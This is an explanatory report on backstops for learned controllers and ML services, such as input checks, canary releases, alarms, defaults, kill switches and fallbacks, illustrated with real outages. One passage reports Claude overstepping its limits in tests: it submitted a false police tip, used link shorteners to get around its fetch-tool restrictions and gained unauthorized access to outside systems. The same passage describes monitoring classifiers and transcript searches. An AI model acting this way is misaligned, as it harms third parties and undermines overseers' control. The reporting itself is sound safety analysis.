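Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller in a working data center for 2,000 hours. They had trained it on existing records, without experiments on the equipment. It cut cooling energy use by 14 to 21% and broke no safety limits.

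Running for 2,000 hours without a violation is a good result, but that is about 12 weeks. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, a clean record of that length shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 670 hours, or once a month. Commercial aviation requires certain failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which no trial of this kind could establish. A fallback with a proven recoverable region is valuable because engineers can show it is safe without waiting for accidents.

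Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its learned controllers were directly running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained and checked them in a simulator before introducing them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that they could use its safety functions. In early results, the process used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less electricity. The evaluation was still under way, and Yokogawa didn't state in the announcement what the savings were measured against or how often the safety functions intervened.

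Such deployments are still uncommon. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control of full-scale data centers as at an early stage. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) says learned control is rare in industrial processes because it lacks certification. It proposes a pre-launch test that limits the probability of approving an unsafe controller, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The test could keep a bad controller out of the plant, but it can't replace a monitor, because the plant may change after the controller has passed.

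## How do operators of machine-learning services use limits, alarms and default models?

Operators of machine-learning services put crude safeguards around a deployed model. They reject impossible inputs, try each new model on a small share of traffic, set alarms on the results, keep a default answer or an older model ready, and install a switch that turns the model off. Each safeguard misses failures that another can catch, and none can act until a signal reveals the problem. During a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, engineers took over two hours to find the cause and less than an hour to fix it.

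### A learning program on every server

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for running learned controllers on the servers of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and measures what these safeguards achieve. Each server runs small management programs for jobs such as checking disks and limiting power. The researchers counted 77 kinds, which at the time relied on fixed rules or offline analysis, and judged that 35% could benefit from learning.

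One of the test programs, SmartOverclock, decides every second whether to run a customer's processor cores at the normal 1.5 gigahertz or speed them up to 1.9 or 2.3. The higher speeds help a job that computes constantly but waste power on one that is waiting for a disk. SmartOverclock learns by trial and error which kind of job is running, using the number of instructions the cores complete per second. On a job that alternated between bursts of work and idling, running the cores constantly at 2.3 gigahertz gave 13% better performance than SmartOverclock but used twice as much power.

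Because the model learns on the server itself, nobody can fully test it before it affects customers. SOL therefore splits each program into two loops. One collects data, trains the model and makes predictions. The other takes actions on schedule, even if the model is late or broken. Developers must write separate checks on the data, the model's accuracy and the overall result, as well as a clean-up routine. They can also add a default prediction. Wang and colleagues introduced faults on a single test server and measured the damage with and without the safeguards.

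### Checks on incoming data

The simplest input check compares each reading with the range of possible values. SmartOverclock discards any instruction count that is negative or higher than the processor could reach at top speed. When the researchers gave 5% of the readings impossible values, performance fell by 17% without this check but stayed at its best level with it. A few bad readings can do this much harm because the model learns from them and then makes worse decisions on good data too.

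The test was easy because every bad reading was outside the permitted range. If a core can complete at most 8 billion instructions per second and its counter sticks at 2 billion, the check accepts every reading because each one is within the range. A novelty detector might accept them too, since 2 billion may be an ordinary value.

A reading can also be correct and still mislead the model. Another test program, SmartHarvest, lends out a customer's idle processor cores and has to return them before the customer needs them. Every 25 milliseconds, it predicts how many the customer will need next. Suppose the customer has eight cores, SmartHarvest has lent out four, and the customer is using the other four. The reading is four, even if the customer's work needs seven. A model trained on such readings will underestimate demand, and SmartHarvest will lend out too many cores.

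SmartHarvest therefore discards readings from periods when the customer was using every available core. This check reduced the increase in the customer's 99th-percentile response time from as much as 40% to well below 10%. But it also removes the busiest periods from the training data, much as Meta's clipping removed part of a surge, so SmartHarvest needs an alarm that responds when customers are short of cores.

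### What happens when a file is too big

A size limit is another input check, and its value depends on what the software does when an input exceeds it. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, and one of its models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program). Website owners can use the scores to block bots. On 18 November 2025, a data file for this model caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025).

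The file lists the model's features, the traits of a request that the model uses to make a prediction. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots. The software reserves memory for the features in advance and accepts at most 200. The model used about 60, so the limit seemed high enough. At 11:05 that day, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file grew past the limit. Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only about 120, which is below the limit.

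Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that processes each request. The two versions failed in different ways:

| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the file | Crashed with an unhandled error | Kept running and scored all traffic zero |
| Effect on visitors | Error pages | Wrongly blocked by some sites |
| Traffic affected | Everything that depended on the bot module | Sites that used the scores to block bots |

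The new proxy's failure did more damage, but it caused visible errors, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. The old proxy's failure affected fewer sites but produced no error messages. If all customers had still been on the old proxy, Cloudflare might have learned of the problem only when website owners complained about missing visitors. A simple alarm on the scores could have caught the old proxy's failure, because real traffic would never all score zero.

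Stopping the service can be the right response to a failed check. A login service, for example, should block people when it can't verify them. Cloudflare's login service, Access, also broke down that day, and people who failed to log in saw an error page. None of them reached the application behind it.

Both proxies would have handled bot scores better by rejecting the oversized file and continuing to use the last good one. The features would have been slightly out of date, but the model would have kept working. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users.

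### Trial releases and rollback

In a trial release, often called a canary release, a small random share of requests goes to the new model and the rest go to the old one. If the new model does clearly worse, the software automatically sends all requests to the old model again, which is called a rollback. Because requests are assigned at random, as in the Puffer trial, a clear difference in results probably comes from the new model.

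The length of the trial depends on the fault. If the new model crashes on every request, a few dozen requests are enough to show it. A small loss of accuracy takes much longer to detect. Suppose the old model is wrong 2% of the time and the new one 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model has to answer about

n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 requests

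where 7.84 follows from the two chosen probabilities. If a service receives 100 requests per second and sends 1% of them to the new model, the trial takes just over an hour and causes about 38 extra errors. Releasing the model to everyone would have caused about 3,800 extra errors in the same hour.

This calculation assumes that the operator quickly learns which answers were wrong. A bank may have to wait months to find out whether a loan will be repaid, so an hour's trial would reveal crashes and delays but not bad predictions. A trial on 1% of traffic can also fail to show that a model becomes too slow under full load.

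Distribution shift is even harder for a trial release to detect. If the traffic changes in a way that neither model's training data covered, both may get worse by the same amount, and the comparison will show no difference. The shift may also happen weeks after the trial ends.

Cloudflare introduced its database change gradually, but each new feature file reached the whole network at once. A file was good or bad depending on whether an updated part of the database had run the query. With a quarter of the database updated, for example, about one file in four would have been bad. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out.

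This pattern made the fault harder to find, and the engineers first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time, although it ran on separate infrastructure, and this added to the suspicion. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, lists failure diagnosis among the main lessons of the outage. The timeline shows how much of the delay came from it:

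- 11:28: The first errors reach customers.
- 11:32 to 13:05: Engineers investigate a storage service that has slowed down because of the fault.
- 13:37: They are confident that the feature file is the cause and concentrate on restoring an earlier version.
- 14:24: They stop the release of new files and confirm that an old one works.
- 14:30: The old file is in place across the network, and most traffic flows normally.
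- 17:06: The last affected services are working again.

Trying each file on 1% of the machines for one minute would probably have revealed the crash and shown that the file caused it. It would also have delayed every defense against new bots by a minute, a drawback for a company that considers rapid distribution critical.

Automatic rollback without a trial group would have been less reliable. Since a new file went out every five minutes, any fault in the network would have appeared within five minutes of a release, whether or not the file caused it. Restoring an old file would have helped only until the next bad one arrived, so a rollback also has to stop further releases, as Cloudflare's engineers did by hand.

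### Alarms on results

An alarm on results can catch faults that input checks and trial releases miss, including changes that happen long after a release. SOL has two such alarms, one that tests whether the model's predictions are any good and one that tests whether the program is harming the server or its customers.

SmartOverclock's model check compares the reward at higher speeds with the reward expected at normal speed. If the average difference over the last ten seconds is too low, SOL overrides the model and uses the normal speed. To test this, the researchers broke the model so that it always chose the highest speed. On a job limited by its disk, power use rose by 268% without the check and by 18% with it. Some of the remaining increase probably came from random trials of higher speeds, which continue so that the model can recover.

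The same broken model did well on a job that always benefits from extra speed. An alarm that monitors results can't detect a model that always gives the same answer as long as that answer happens to be right, so the fault would become visible only when the job changed.

The second alarm doesn't use the model at all. It measures the share of processor cycles that do useful work:

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / all cycles

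If 300 of 1,000 cycles are active but 250 of those are stalled, α is 0.05, and a faster processor would hardly help. The alarm returns the cores to normal speed when the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds is below a threshold. After a long busy period, this takes about 90 seconds of idling, because the percentile stays high until fewer than a tenth of the readings are high. About 10 seconds of activity then ends the alarm. This design avoids needlessly interrupting useful work, but it wastes some power at the start of each idle period.

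A third program, SmartMemory, shows why having both alarms can help. It moves less-used data from fast memory to a slower, cheaper kind, with the goal of keeping at least 80% of memory accesses in the fast kind. The researchers tested it on a deliberately difficult job that repeatedly ran for 150 seconds and then slept for 80. SmartMemory met the goal 66% of the time with no safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

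With only the alarm on memory accesses, SmartMemory recovered immediately from some sudden changes. But about 800 seconds into the test, the model became inaccurate for several rounds of learning, and the alarm took minutes to correct the problem. The alarm moves at most 100 blocks of data back to fast memory each time it goes off, while the faulty model can keep making new mistakes. When the researchers added the model check, SOL stopped using the bad predictions and the violation didn't occur.

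The model check needs some correct answers for comparison. SmartMemory gets them by scanning a random 10% of memory at the highest rate and counting how many accesses its usual, slower scans would have missed. If they would have missed more than 25%, it rejects the model's predictions. Correct answers are harder to get in bot detection, because a website can't easily verify which visitors are human. An operator may have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the average score.

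### Default answers and older models

When a model's prediction fails a check, SOL replaces it with a default that is meant to be safe but less efficient. SmartOverclock's default is to return to normal speed, and SmartMemory's is to move only the coldest 5% of data to slow memory. Unlike a circuit breaker, which would cut the rejected model off, SOL keeps it running and learning, and uses its predictions again once they pass the check.

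Defaults also help when a model's predictions arrive late. Every prediction in SOL has an expiry time, because even a good forecast soon goes out of date. Wang and colleagues froze SmartOverclock's model for 30 seconds just as a job finished and left its cores idle. A version that waited for the next prediction kept the cores at high speed and used 36% more power. The normal version waited five seconds, switched to the default speed and used 3% more.

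In SmartHarvest, a one-second delay made a customer's slowest responses take up to 30% longer if the program waited for the model. Returning all the borrowed cores by default reduced this increase by up to a factor of three. Some slowdown remained because the default could take effect only after a prediction was overdue.

A badly chosen default can do as much harm as a wrong prediction. Cloudflare's old proxy in effect defaulted to a score of zero, which marked everyone as a bot. A default that marked everyone as human would have avoided blocking real visitors but let in all the bots. A shop might prefer that for its product pages, but a bank might not for its login page. A separate signal for "no score available" would let each website owner decide.

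An older model is often a better substitute than a fixed answer if the fault is in the new model. Cloudflare's old feature file worked because the traffic had not changed. If it had, the older model might have done no better than the new one, since its training data would have been at least as out of date.

The older version can also share the fault. At 13:05, before anyone had identified the bad file, Cloudflare moved two services to an earlier version of its proxy. That version was receiving the same file and also had the problem, but with milder effects, so the move reduced the damage without ending it.

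### A switch that turns the model off

The last safeguard is a switch that removes the model from service. In SOL, this switch is a clean-up routine that stops the program and returns the server to a normal state. Engineers can run the routine at any time, more than once if necessary, without knowing how the program works. The routine works even if the program has crashed or frozen.

Turning a model off doesn't always undo what it has done. SmartMemory's routine moves data back to fast memory only until the fast memory is full, so if other work has taken up the space, some data stays in slow memory.

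After its outage, Cloudflare planned to add more switches that can disable a feature across its whole network. Turning off the bot module would have let traffic through without bot scores, which most websites would surely have preferred to error pages. But the engineers would still have needed to know which module to turn off, and for the first two hours they were looking for the cause elsewhere.

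The total delay in responding to a problem is the time needed to notice it, decide what to do and do it. A faster switch shortens only the last step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows why the first step matters. During tests and internal work, Claude, the company's AI model, took actions on live websites that it should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

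In one case, a test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to a report relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. Even a switch that worked in a millisecond would not have helped during that time, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

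Searching records afterward can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered in August.

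Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. The first scan made the search practical, but Claude could not find incidents in transcripts that the scan had not selected.

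A check before each action can provide a much earlier signal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. However, a classifier like this might not have stopped the false tip, because that test was supposed to use live websites.

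Some of the October cases also show that a model can get around a simple limit. Claude used link-shortening services to avoid restrictions in its web-fetching tool. Unlike a pump with a pressure switch, an AI model that can use other tools can look for ways around a limit, so the limit has to cover many more routes.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Without live access, the company doesn't have to recognize each harmful action in time to block it. But the suspension also rules out harmless tests on live websites, which makes it harder to learn how Claude behaves there.

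## When does a backstop fail or make matters worse?

A backstop fails when it broke after its last use and nobody noticed, or when one fault disables both it and the controller it protects. It makes matters worse when its action adds to the problem, for example by sending more work to an overloaded database. Regular use and separate sensors reduce the risk of failure. Harmful side effects are harder to find in advance, because a backstop that works in a test of one machine can still bring down a whole system.

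### The argument against fallback

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at AWS, argues that online services should almost never use a fallback, meaning a different way of getting the same result when the usual way fails. One reason is that the fallback's code goes untested. Suppose a program uses slower disk storage when a request for memory fails. A developer can fake the failed request in a test, but a real failure usually means that the whole machine is short of memory, which is much harder to reproduce at the right moment. Years may pass before the fallback runs on a customer's machine, and by then the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works.

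The fallback also runs when conditions are worst. In this example, the customer has a slow program on a machine that is already under strain, and other programs may need the same disk. Even error messages can cause trouble this way, because a program that normally writes a few a day may suddenly write thousands a second, which can fill the disk or crash the program.

Gabrielson also asks why anyone would keep a second method that is worse than the first. If the second method is more reliable, the service could use it all the time. With learned controllers, there is a good reason to keep both, because Pensieve did better than the buffer rule on familiar connections and usually worse on unfamiliar ones. But the points about untested code and bad timing still apply, because a rule that acts only in unfamiliar conditions may sit unused for years.

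### The Amazon outage of 2001

Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began showing up-to-date shipping speeds for every product. The information was in a supply-chain database, and some pages listed 25 or more products, so the database couldn't keep up with the queries. Engineers therefore gave each web server a cache, a separate program that stored recent answers. If a server's cache failed, the server went back to querying the database directly.

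This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. The web servers' processes were all stuck waiting for it, so they couldn't serve any pages. Amazon's fulfillment centers worldwide relied on the same database, and they stopped work too. Without the fallback, the only effect would have been that the website stopped showing shipping speeds.

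An engineer who tested the fallback by switching off one cache would have seen it work and could have missed the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 web servers each look up 200 shipping speeds per second, their caches answer 95% of these lookups, and the database can handle 3,000 queries per second. The database normally receives 1,000 queries per second. One failed cache adds 190, and ten failed caches bring the total to only 2,900. If all 100 fail, the database receives 20,000 queries per second, almost seven times its capacity.

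In AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*, Joe Magerramov describes a similar failure at home. When his internet provider had an outage, he connected his laptop through his phone. Many of his neighbors did the same, and the cellular network slowed down. To avoid such surges, AWS engineers add small random differences to the thresholds at which servers change their behavior. This helps if the surge is brief, but it would not have saved the database in the example, which fails once 11 caches are down, even if they fail gradually.

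Amazon's fallback was dangerous because it used much more of a scarce resource than the normal method did. Many simple rules use less, so the 2001 outage is weaker evidence against them. The buffer rule, for example, needs less computation than Pensieve, and a shop that replaces its recommendations with a stored list of bestsellers reduces the load on its servers. Gabrielson also relies on one company's experience, and he doesn't say how many of its fallbacks worked.

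### Running both methods all the time

Gabrielson prefers to make the main method more reliable or let the calling program retry. Another option is to deliver data before anyone needs it. AWS sends security credentials to its customers' servers in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so an interruption in delivery does no immediate harm.

If a service does need a second method, he recommends running both continuously and randomly choosing which answer to use. Each method then handles real traffic every day, so a fault in either shows up while the other still works. If Amazon's web servers had sent half their lookups directly to the database, they would probably have overloaded it on the first day, and the engineers would have known the fallback was useless.

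The chiller trials exercised their fallback in a similar way: BCOOLER and the fixed rules alternated daily, so the rules ran each plant about half of the time. An operator who no longer needed the comparison could run the rules less often. If the learned controller saves 9% and the rules run on one day in 20, the average saving falls only to about 8.6%. However, if none of those days falls in a heat wave, the operator learns that the rules work under ordinary conditions but still doesn't know how they would perform in a heat wave.

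An emergency shutdown can't share the work like this. A valve that closes to keep a tank from overflowing also stops production, so nobody would close it on randomly chosen days. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that testing a powder canister that suppresses explosions would destroy it. It also says that operators can't test some other parts in the usual way while the plant is running, or can't test them without exposing workers to high pressure or toxic materials.

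Part of a shutdown system can still run continuously. Software could read the tank's level every second and record whether the trip would act. This would test the sensor and the calculation, but the valve would still need a scheduled test.

### Hidden failures between tests

A broken trip looks the same as a working trip that has had no reason to act. The longer it goes without a test, the more likely it is to be broken. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the standard approximation:

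average probability of failure = λ·T / 2

Here λ is the number of dangerous hidden failures per year, and T is the number of years between tests. The probability that the trip is broken is close to zero just after a successful test and rises steadily to about λ·T just before the next one, so it averages about λ·T/2. If λ is 0.02, a trip tested every year will fail about 1% of the times the plant needs it. If it is tested every five years, it will fail about 5% of the time.

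A test that checks only some parts of a trip is less useful than it seems. HSE gives the example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures per year, in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. The average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 3.2%. Operators can also move the valve a little way every three months without stopping the plant. This reveals a stuck valve, for example, but not one that fails to close completely. The partial test covers failures with a combined rate of 0.009 per year, which leaves 0.007:

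0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 0.015

The partial test cuts the probability to about 1.5%. Running the test every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from parts that the test doesn't check.

The same formula can roughly indicate how often to run a software fallback. Suppose changes elsewhere in a service break the fallback once every five years on average, so λ is 0.2. If engineers run it once a year, it will be broken 10% of the time, but if they run it every week, it will be broken about 0.2% of the time. The formula doesn't cover design mistakes, such as Amazon's fallback, which could never have handled the failure of every cache.

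HSE limits the formula to trips that have to act no more than about once a year. A circuit breaker that opens every day is different because its activations can reveal that it is broken. Guidance from NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and a research institute, notes that the industrial standard permits two measures of reliability for trips that act often but doesn't explain how to choose between them.

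### When both layers fail for the same reason

Two layers of protection can be far more reliable than one if they fail independently. In Magerramov's example, two servers each have a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is 0.000001%.

Suppose a learned controller fails on 1 in 20 of the occasions when a plant is in danger, and a trip fails on 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail on 1 occasion in 2,000. Now suppose the controller and the trip use the same sensor, and that sensor fails on 1 occasion in 200. The total failure rate of each layer is still the same, but half of the trip's failures now come from the sensor. The probability that both layers fail is

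0.005 + 0.995 × 0.045 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0052

or about 1 in 190. The first term is the sensor's failure rate. The second covers occasions when the sensor works but both layers fail for other reasons. Sharing a sensor has made a joint failure about ten times as likely.

The trip still fails only 1% of the time overall, so its test records would look fine. But when the learned controller has failed, which is when the trip is needed, the trip fails about 10% of the time. Improving the valve would hardly help, because even with a perfect valve, both layers would fail whenever the sensor they share did, or 1 time in 200. Giving the trip its own sensor would help much more.

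A shared sensor is fairly easy to find on a diagram. Magerramov lists causes of failure that are harder to see, such as a manufacturing defect in a batch of parts or an operator's command that reaches every server at once. Servers that run the same software also have the same bugs and limits, so a load that crashes one can crash the rest.

Novel conditions can also cause the controller and its backstop to fail together. An unusually cold night might fall outside a learned controller's training data and also freeze the pipe that leads to the trip's pressure sensor. The trip may pass every test on ordinary days and still be much less reliable on the nights when the controller's forecast is wrong. Multiplying the two average failure rates would then underestimate the chance that both fail at once.

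### The Buncefield explosion

Separate sensors don't guarantee independence either. On 11 December 2005, a gasoline tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapor exploded. Neither of the tank's two level-measuring devices worked. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report on the underlying causes, traces both failures to how companies designed, maintained and managed the equipment.

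Tank 912 could hold 6 million liters. A gauge displayed its level in the control room and set off alarms at three heights. An independent high-level switch above these was a threshold trip that would sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

At 03:05, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. All three alarms used its reading, so none of them could sound, and the supervisors normally relied on them to know when to act. The tank kept filling at 550 cubic meters an hour, then faster near the end. The high-level switch didn't act, and at 05:37 gasoline began to spill from vents in the roof. A white cloud spread to about 360 meters across. It exploded just after someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, probably because the alarm started a water pump that made a spark. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

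The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm, as a full tank would. Lowering it tested switches that guarded against a low level, but on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle position between tests. The company that installed the switch thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and didn't fit it. After a test, the lever could therefore stay in the lower position or fall into it.

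More frequent tests would probably not have helped. A technician who found the lever down and raised it would have heard the alarm, recorded a pass and left the lever unsecured again. The formula for hidden failures assumes that a test leaves the trip in working order, but this test could leave it disabled.

The gauge and the switch measured the level in different ways, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Neither the contractor nor the site's managers dealt effectively with signs of trouble. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always record the fault. The operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

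Staff had also used tanks with broken switches before. By early April 2004, they knew that Tank 912's previous switch didn't work, but they kept using the tank and didn't have a new switch until 1 July. A neighboring tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months.

According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge made the site depend more on the switch, but the switch was often inoperable, which made the site depend more on the gauge. Managers didn't examine the two problems together. A second layer can hide faults in the first and make them seem less urgent.

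Comparing the tank's level reading with the flow of fuel into it could have exposed the stuck gauge long before the tank was full. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the level stayed the same while fuel flowed in. The supervisors couldn't easily make this check themselves because they had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline.

### Load shedding against load balancing

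At Buncefield, neither layer acted. Backstops can also cause trouble when they all act as designed. Google's *Managing Load*, a chapter from its workbook on running reliable services, illustrates this with Dressy, a fictional online dress shop. Dressy has servers in three regions. A load balancer divides requests among the regions according to how busy their processors are. Engineers have recently added load shedding, a backstop that makes a server reject some requests when its processor use reaches a limit. The problem develops in five steps:

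1. Traffic rises from 90 requests per second in each region. Region A reaches 120 slightly before the others, and its processors reach the limit of 80%.
2. Servers in region A reject 10% of new requests, then 20%, then 50%. Rejecting a request takes very little work, so processor use stays at 80%.
3. The load balancer counts rejected requests as completed work. When region A receives 240 requests per second and rejects half of them, it seems to be twice as efficient as the others.
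4. The load balancer sends more traffic to region A. Its servers reject a larger share, which makes the region look even more efficient.
5. By 11:10, region A receives 400 requests per second, while regions B and C receive 40 each. Most requests to region A return errors.

On these figures, each region can serve about 120 requests per second. Total demand is 480, so even a perfect load balancer would have left 120 unserved, or 25%. Instead, region A serves 120 and regions B and C together serve 80, which leaves 280 unserved, or 58%. Load shedding protects the servers in region A from overload, but it also causes the load balancer to leave most of the capacity in regions B and C idle.

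Google's solution is to count each error as 120% processor use. Region A then looks overloaded, and the load balancer sends traffic elsewhere.

Autoscaling can conflict with both systems. Google recommends setting the thresholds so that a service adds servers before it starts rejecting requests. Kubernetes multiplies the current number of replicas by the ratio of measured to target processor use. If load shedding holds processor use at 80% and the target is also 80%, the ratio is 1 and the autoscaler adds nothing, however many requests the servers reject. With a target of 60%, it adds replicas, but only a third more at a time, because the measurement doesn't include the demand that the servers reject.

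Autoscaling and load balancing can also reinforce each other. If the autoscaler adds servers in the region closest to most users, the load balancer may send more traffic there, which leads the autoscaler to add still more. Eventually, nearly all capacity could be in one region, leaving the others too small to take over if it failed. A minimum number of servers in each region limits this risk.

### Reactions that add to the load

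A reactive rule works only if its action reduces the problem. Google describes a case in which an autoscaler makes the problem worse. A database starts to fail, so requests get stuck on the web servers and use up their resources. The autoscaler adds web servers, which send more requests to the failing database and can keep it from recovering. A maximum number of servers limits the damage, and a switch that turns off autoscaling lets an engineer end the cycle.

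Automatic retries had a similar effect after the launch of Pokémon GO in 2016. Its developer, Niantic, had tested its systems at five times its most optimistic traffic estimate, but actual traffic reached nearly 50 times the estimate. When the game moved to a different Google load balancer, Niantic's servers became so slow that requests timed out. The load balancer then sent some of those requests again, which added to the load. The surge also slowed the load balancer's own software and effectively halved its worldwide capacity, so other Google customers had delays too.

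The app on players' phones also retried failed requests, once immediately and then at fixed intervals. When a shared server restarted, it returned many errors at nearly the same time, so many phones retried together. These bursts reached 20 times the previous global peak. Google's engineers gave the game a separate group of load-balancing machines and limited how much traffic those machines would accept. This crude limit let Niantic restore the service. Niantic later made the app wait longer after each failed attempt and randomly varied the delays.

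### Removing healthy servers

A backstop can also do damage when it reacts to a false measurement. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in Northern Virginia that began with a database service and spread to others, including a load balancer that regularly checks its machines and stops sending traffic to any that fail the check.

During the recovery, new machines went into service before their network settings had reached them, so some health checks failed even though the machines behind them were healthy. The results alternated between pass and fail, and the system repeatedly removed machines and put them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered a larger backstop, which directed traffic away from whole groups of data centers. Customers had connection errors if the remaining machines couldn't carry the load.

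AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic removal of data centers, which brought the healthy machines back into service and ended the errors. The company is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way. With this limit, a load balancer may keep some broken machines in service during a real failure, but if most of the machines appear to fail at once, the health check itself may well be at fault.

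Another AWS backstop didn't act at all. The company's support website relied on a system that supplied customers' account information, and engineers had designed the website to bypass this system if it failed to respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers instead, so the bypass didn't activate and the website blocked legitimate customers. Like a circuit breaker that counts only timeouts, the bypass covered only one kind of failure. Cloudflare's limit on file size did trigger, but it crashed the new proxy.

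### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a series of protective disconnections contributed to a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. Power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes how these disconnections spread. Plants with a combined output of 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, followed by another 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later.

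Each trip could protect one plant and make conditions worse for the others. Some of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid and affects its voltage. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, at least ten of the trips didn't comply with requirements. Some relays acted instantly on a voltage measured away from the plant's connection to the grid. Bialek (2026) notes that the transmission voltage was still below its upper limit of 435 kilovolts during the second group of trips.

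Losing so many plants left the grid short of power, and its frequency began to fall. At 12:33:19, the drop triggered another backstop, automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to match demand to supply. This is the right response to a simple shortage. But those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, and disconnecting them reduced the flow through the transmission lines, which raises the lines' voltage. Bialek concludes that it inadvertently led to further trips. About ten seconds after load shedding began, the whole peninsula was without power.

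It is hard to tell how much the load shedding contributed to the collapse, because the cascade was well under way before the shedding began. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), the whole system collapsed within about 30 seconds of the first overvoltage trips. Load shedding started about 22 seconds after the trips in Granada.

ENTSO-E's panel says load shedding couldn't stop the collapse because the underlying problem was overvoltage. The panel calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, so the condition was new to the backstop too. The load-shedding rule acted on frequency, which was falling, so it responded as it would to any power shortage. The panel recommends updating these emergency plans to deal with fast changes in voltage.

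## When does a backstop hide that the learned part is failing?

A backstop hides a failing learned controller when people judge the system only by its final results, because the backstop corrects most of the controller's mistakes before they affect those results. The failure becomes visible when the backstop can no longer keep up or when someone removes it. A backstop can also hide mistakes during training, and the controller may then never learn to work without it. Counting how often the backstop acts is an easy way to detect hidden failures, and it is one of the few remedies with experimental support.

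### What the final results conceal

Suppose an autoscaler's forecast misses 30% of traffic surges. A queue trigger acts on every missed surge and adds capacity in time for 95% of them. The share of surges that users notice is

0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

If the forecast deteriorates and misses 60% of surges, users notice only 3% of all surges. Even if it missed every surge, they would notice only 5%.

Now suppose new servers start taking longer to come online, and the trigger responds in time for only 80% of the surges the forecast misses. Users now notice 12% of surges, twice the 6% they would have noticed with the original forecast. Engineers who look only at recent changes may blame the slow servers for all of the damage and overlook the forecast's hidden deterioration.

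An operator can detect the problem much sooner by counting the trigger's activations, which rise from 30 to 60 per 100 surges when the forecast deteriorates. By the formula used earlier for trial releases, reliably detecting that rise takes about 40 surges before the change and 40 after it, compared with about 1,500 before and 1,500 after for a rise in user-visible failures from 1.5% to 3%. At 20 surges a month, the operator would need two months of data on each side for activations and more than six years for failures.

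Lower costs can also hide a broken forecast. If an autoscaler runs the larger of its predicted and reactive capacities, a forecast that always returns zero leaves capacity to be set by the reactive rule alone, and the first visible effect may be a lower server bill.

### Bainbridge's warning

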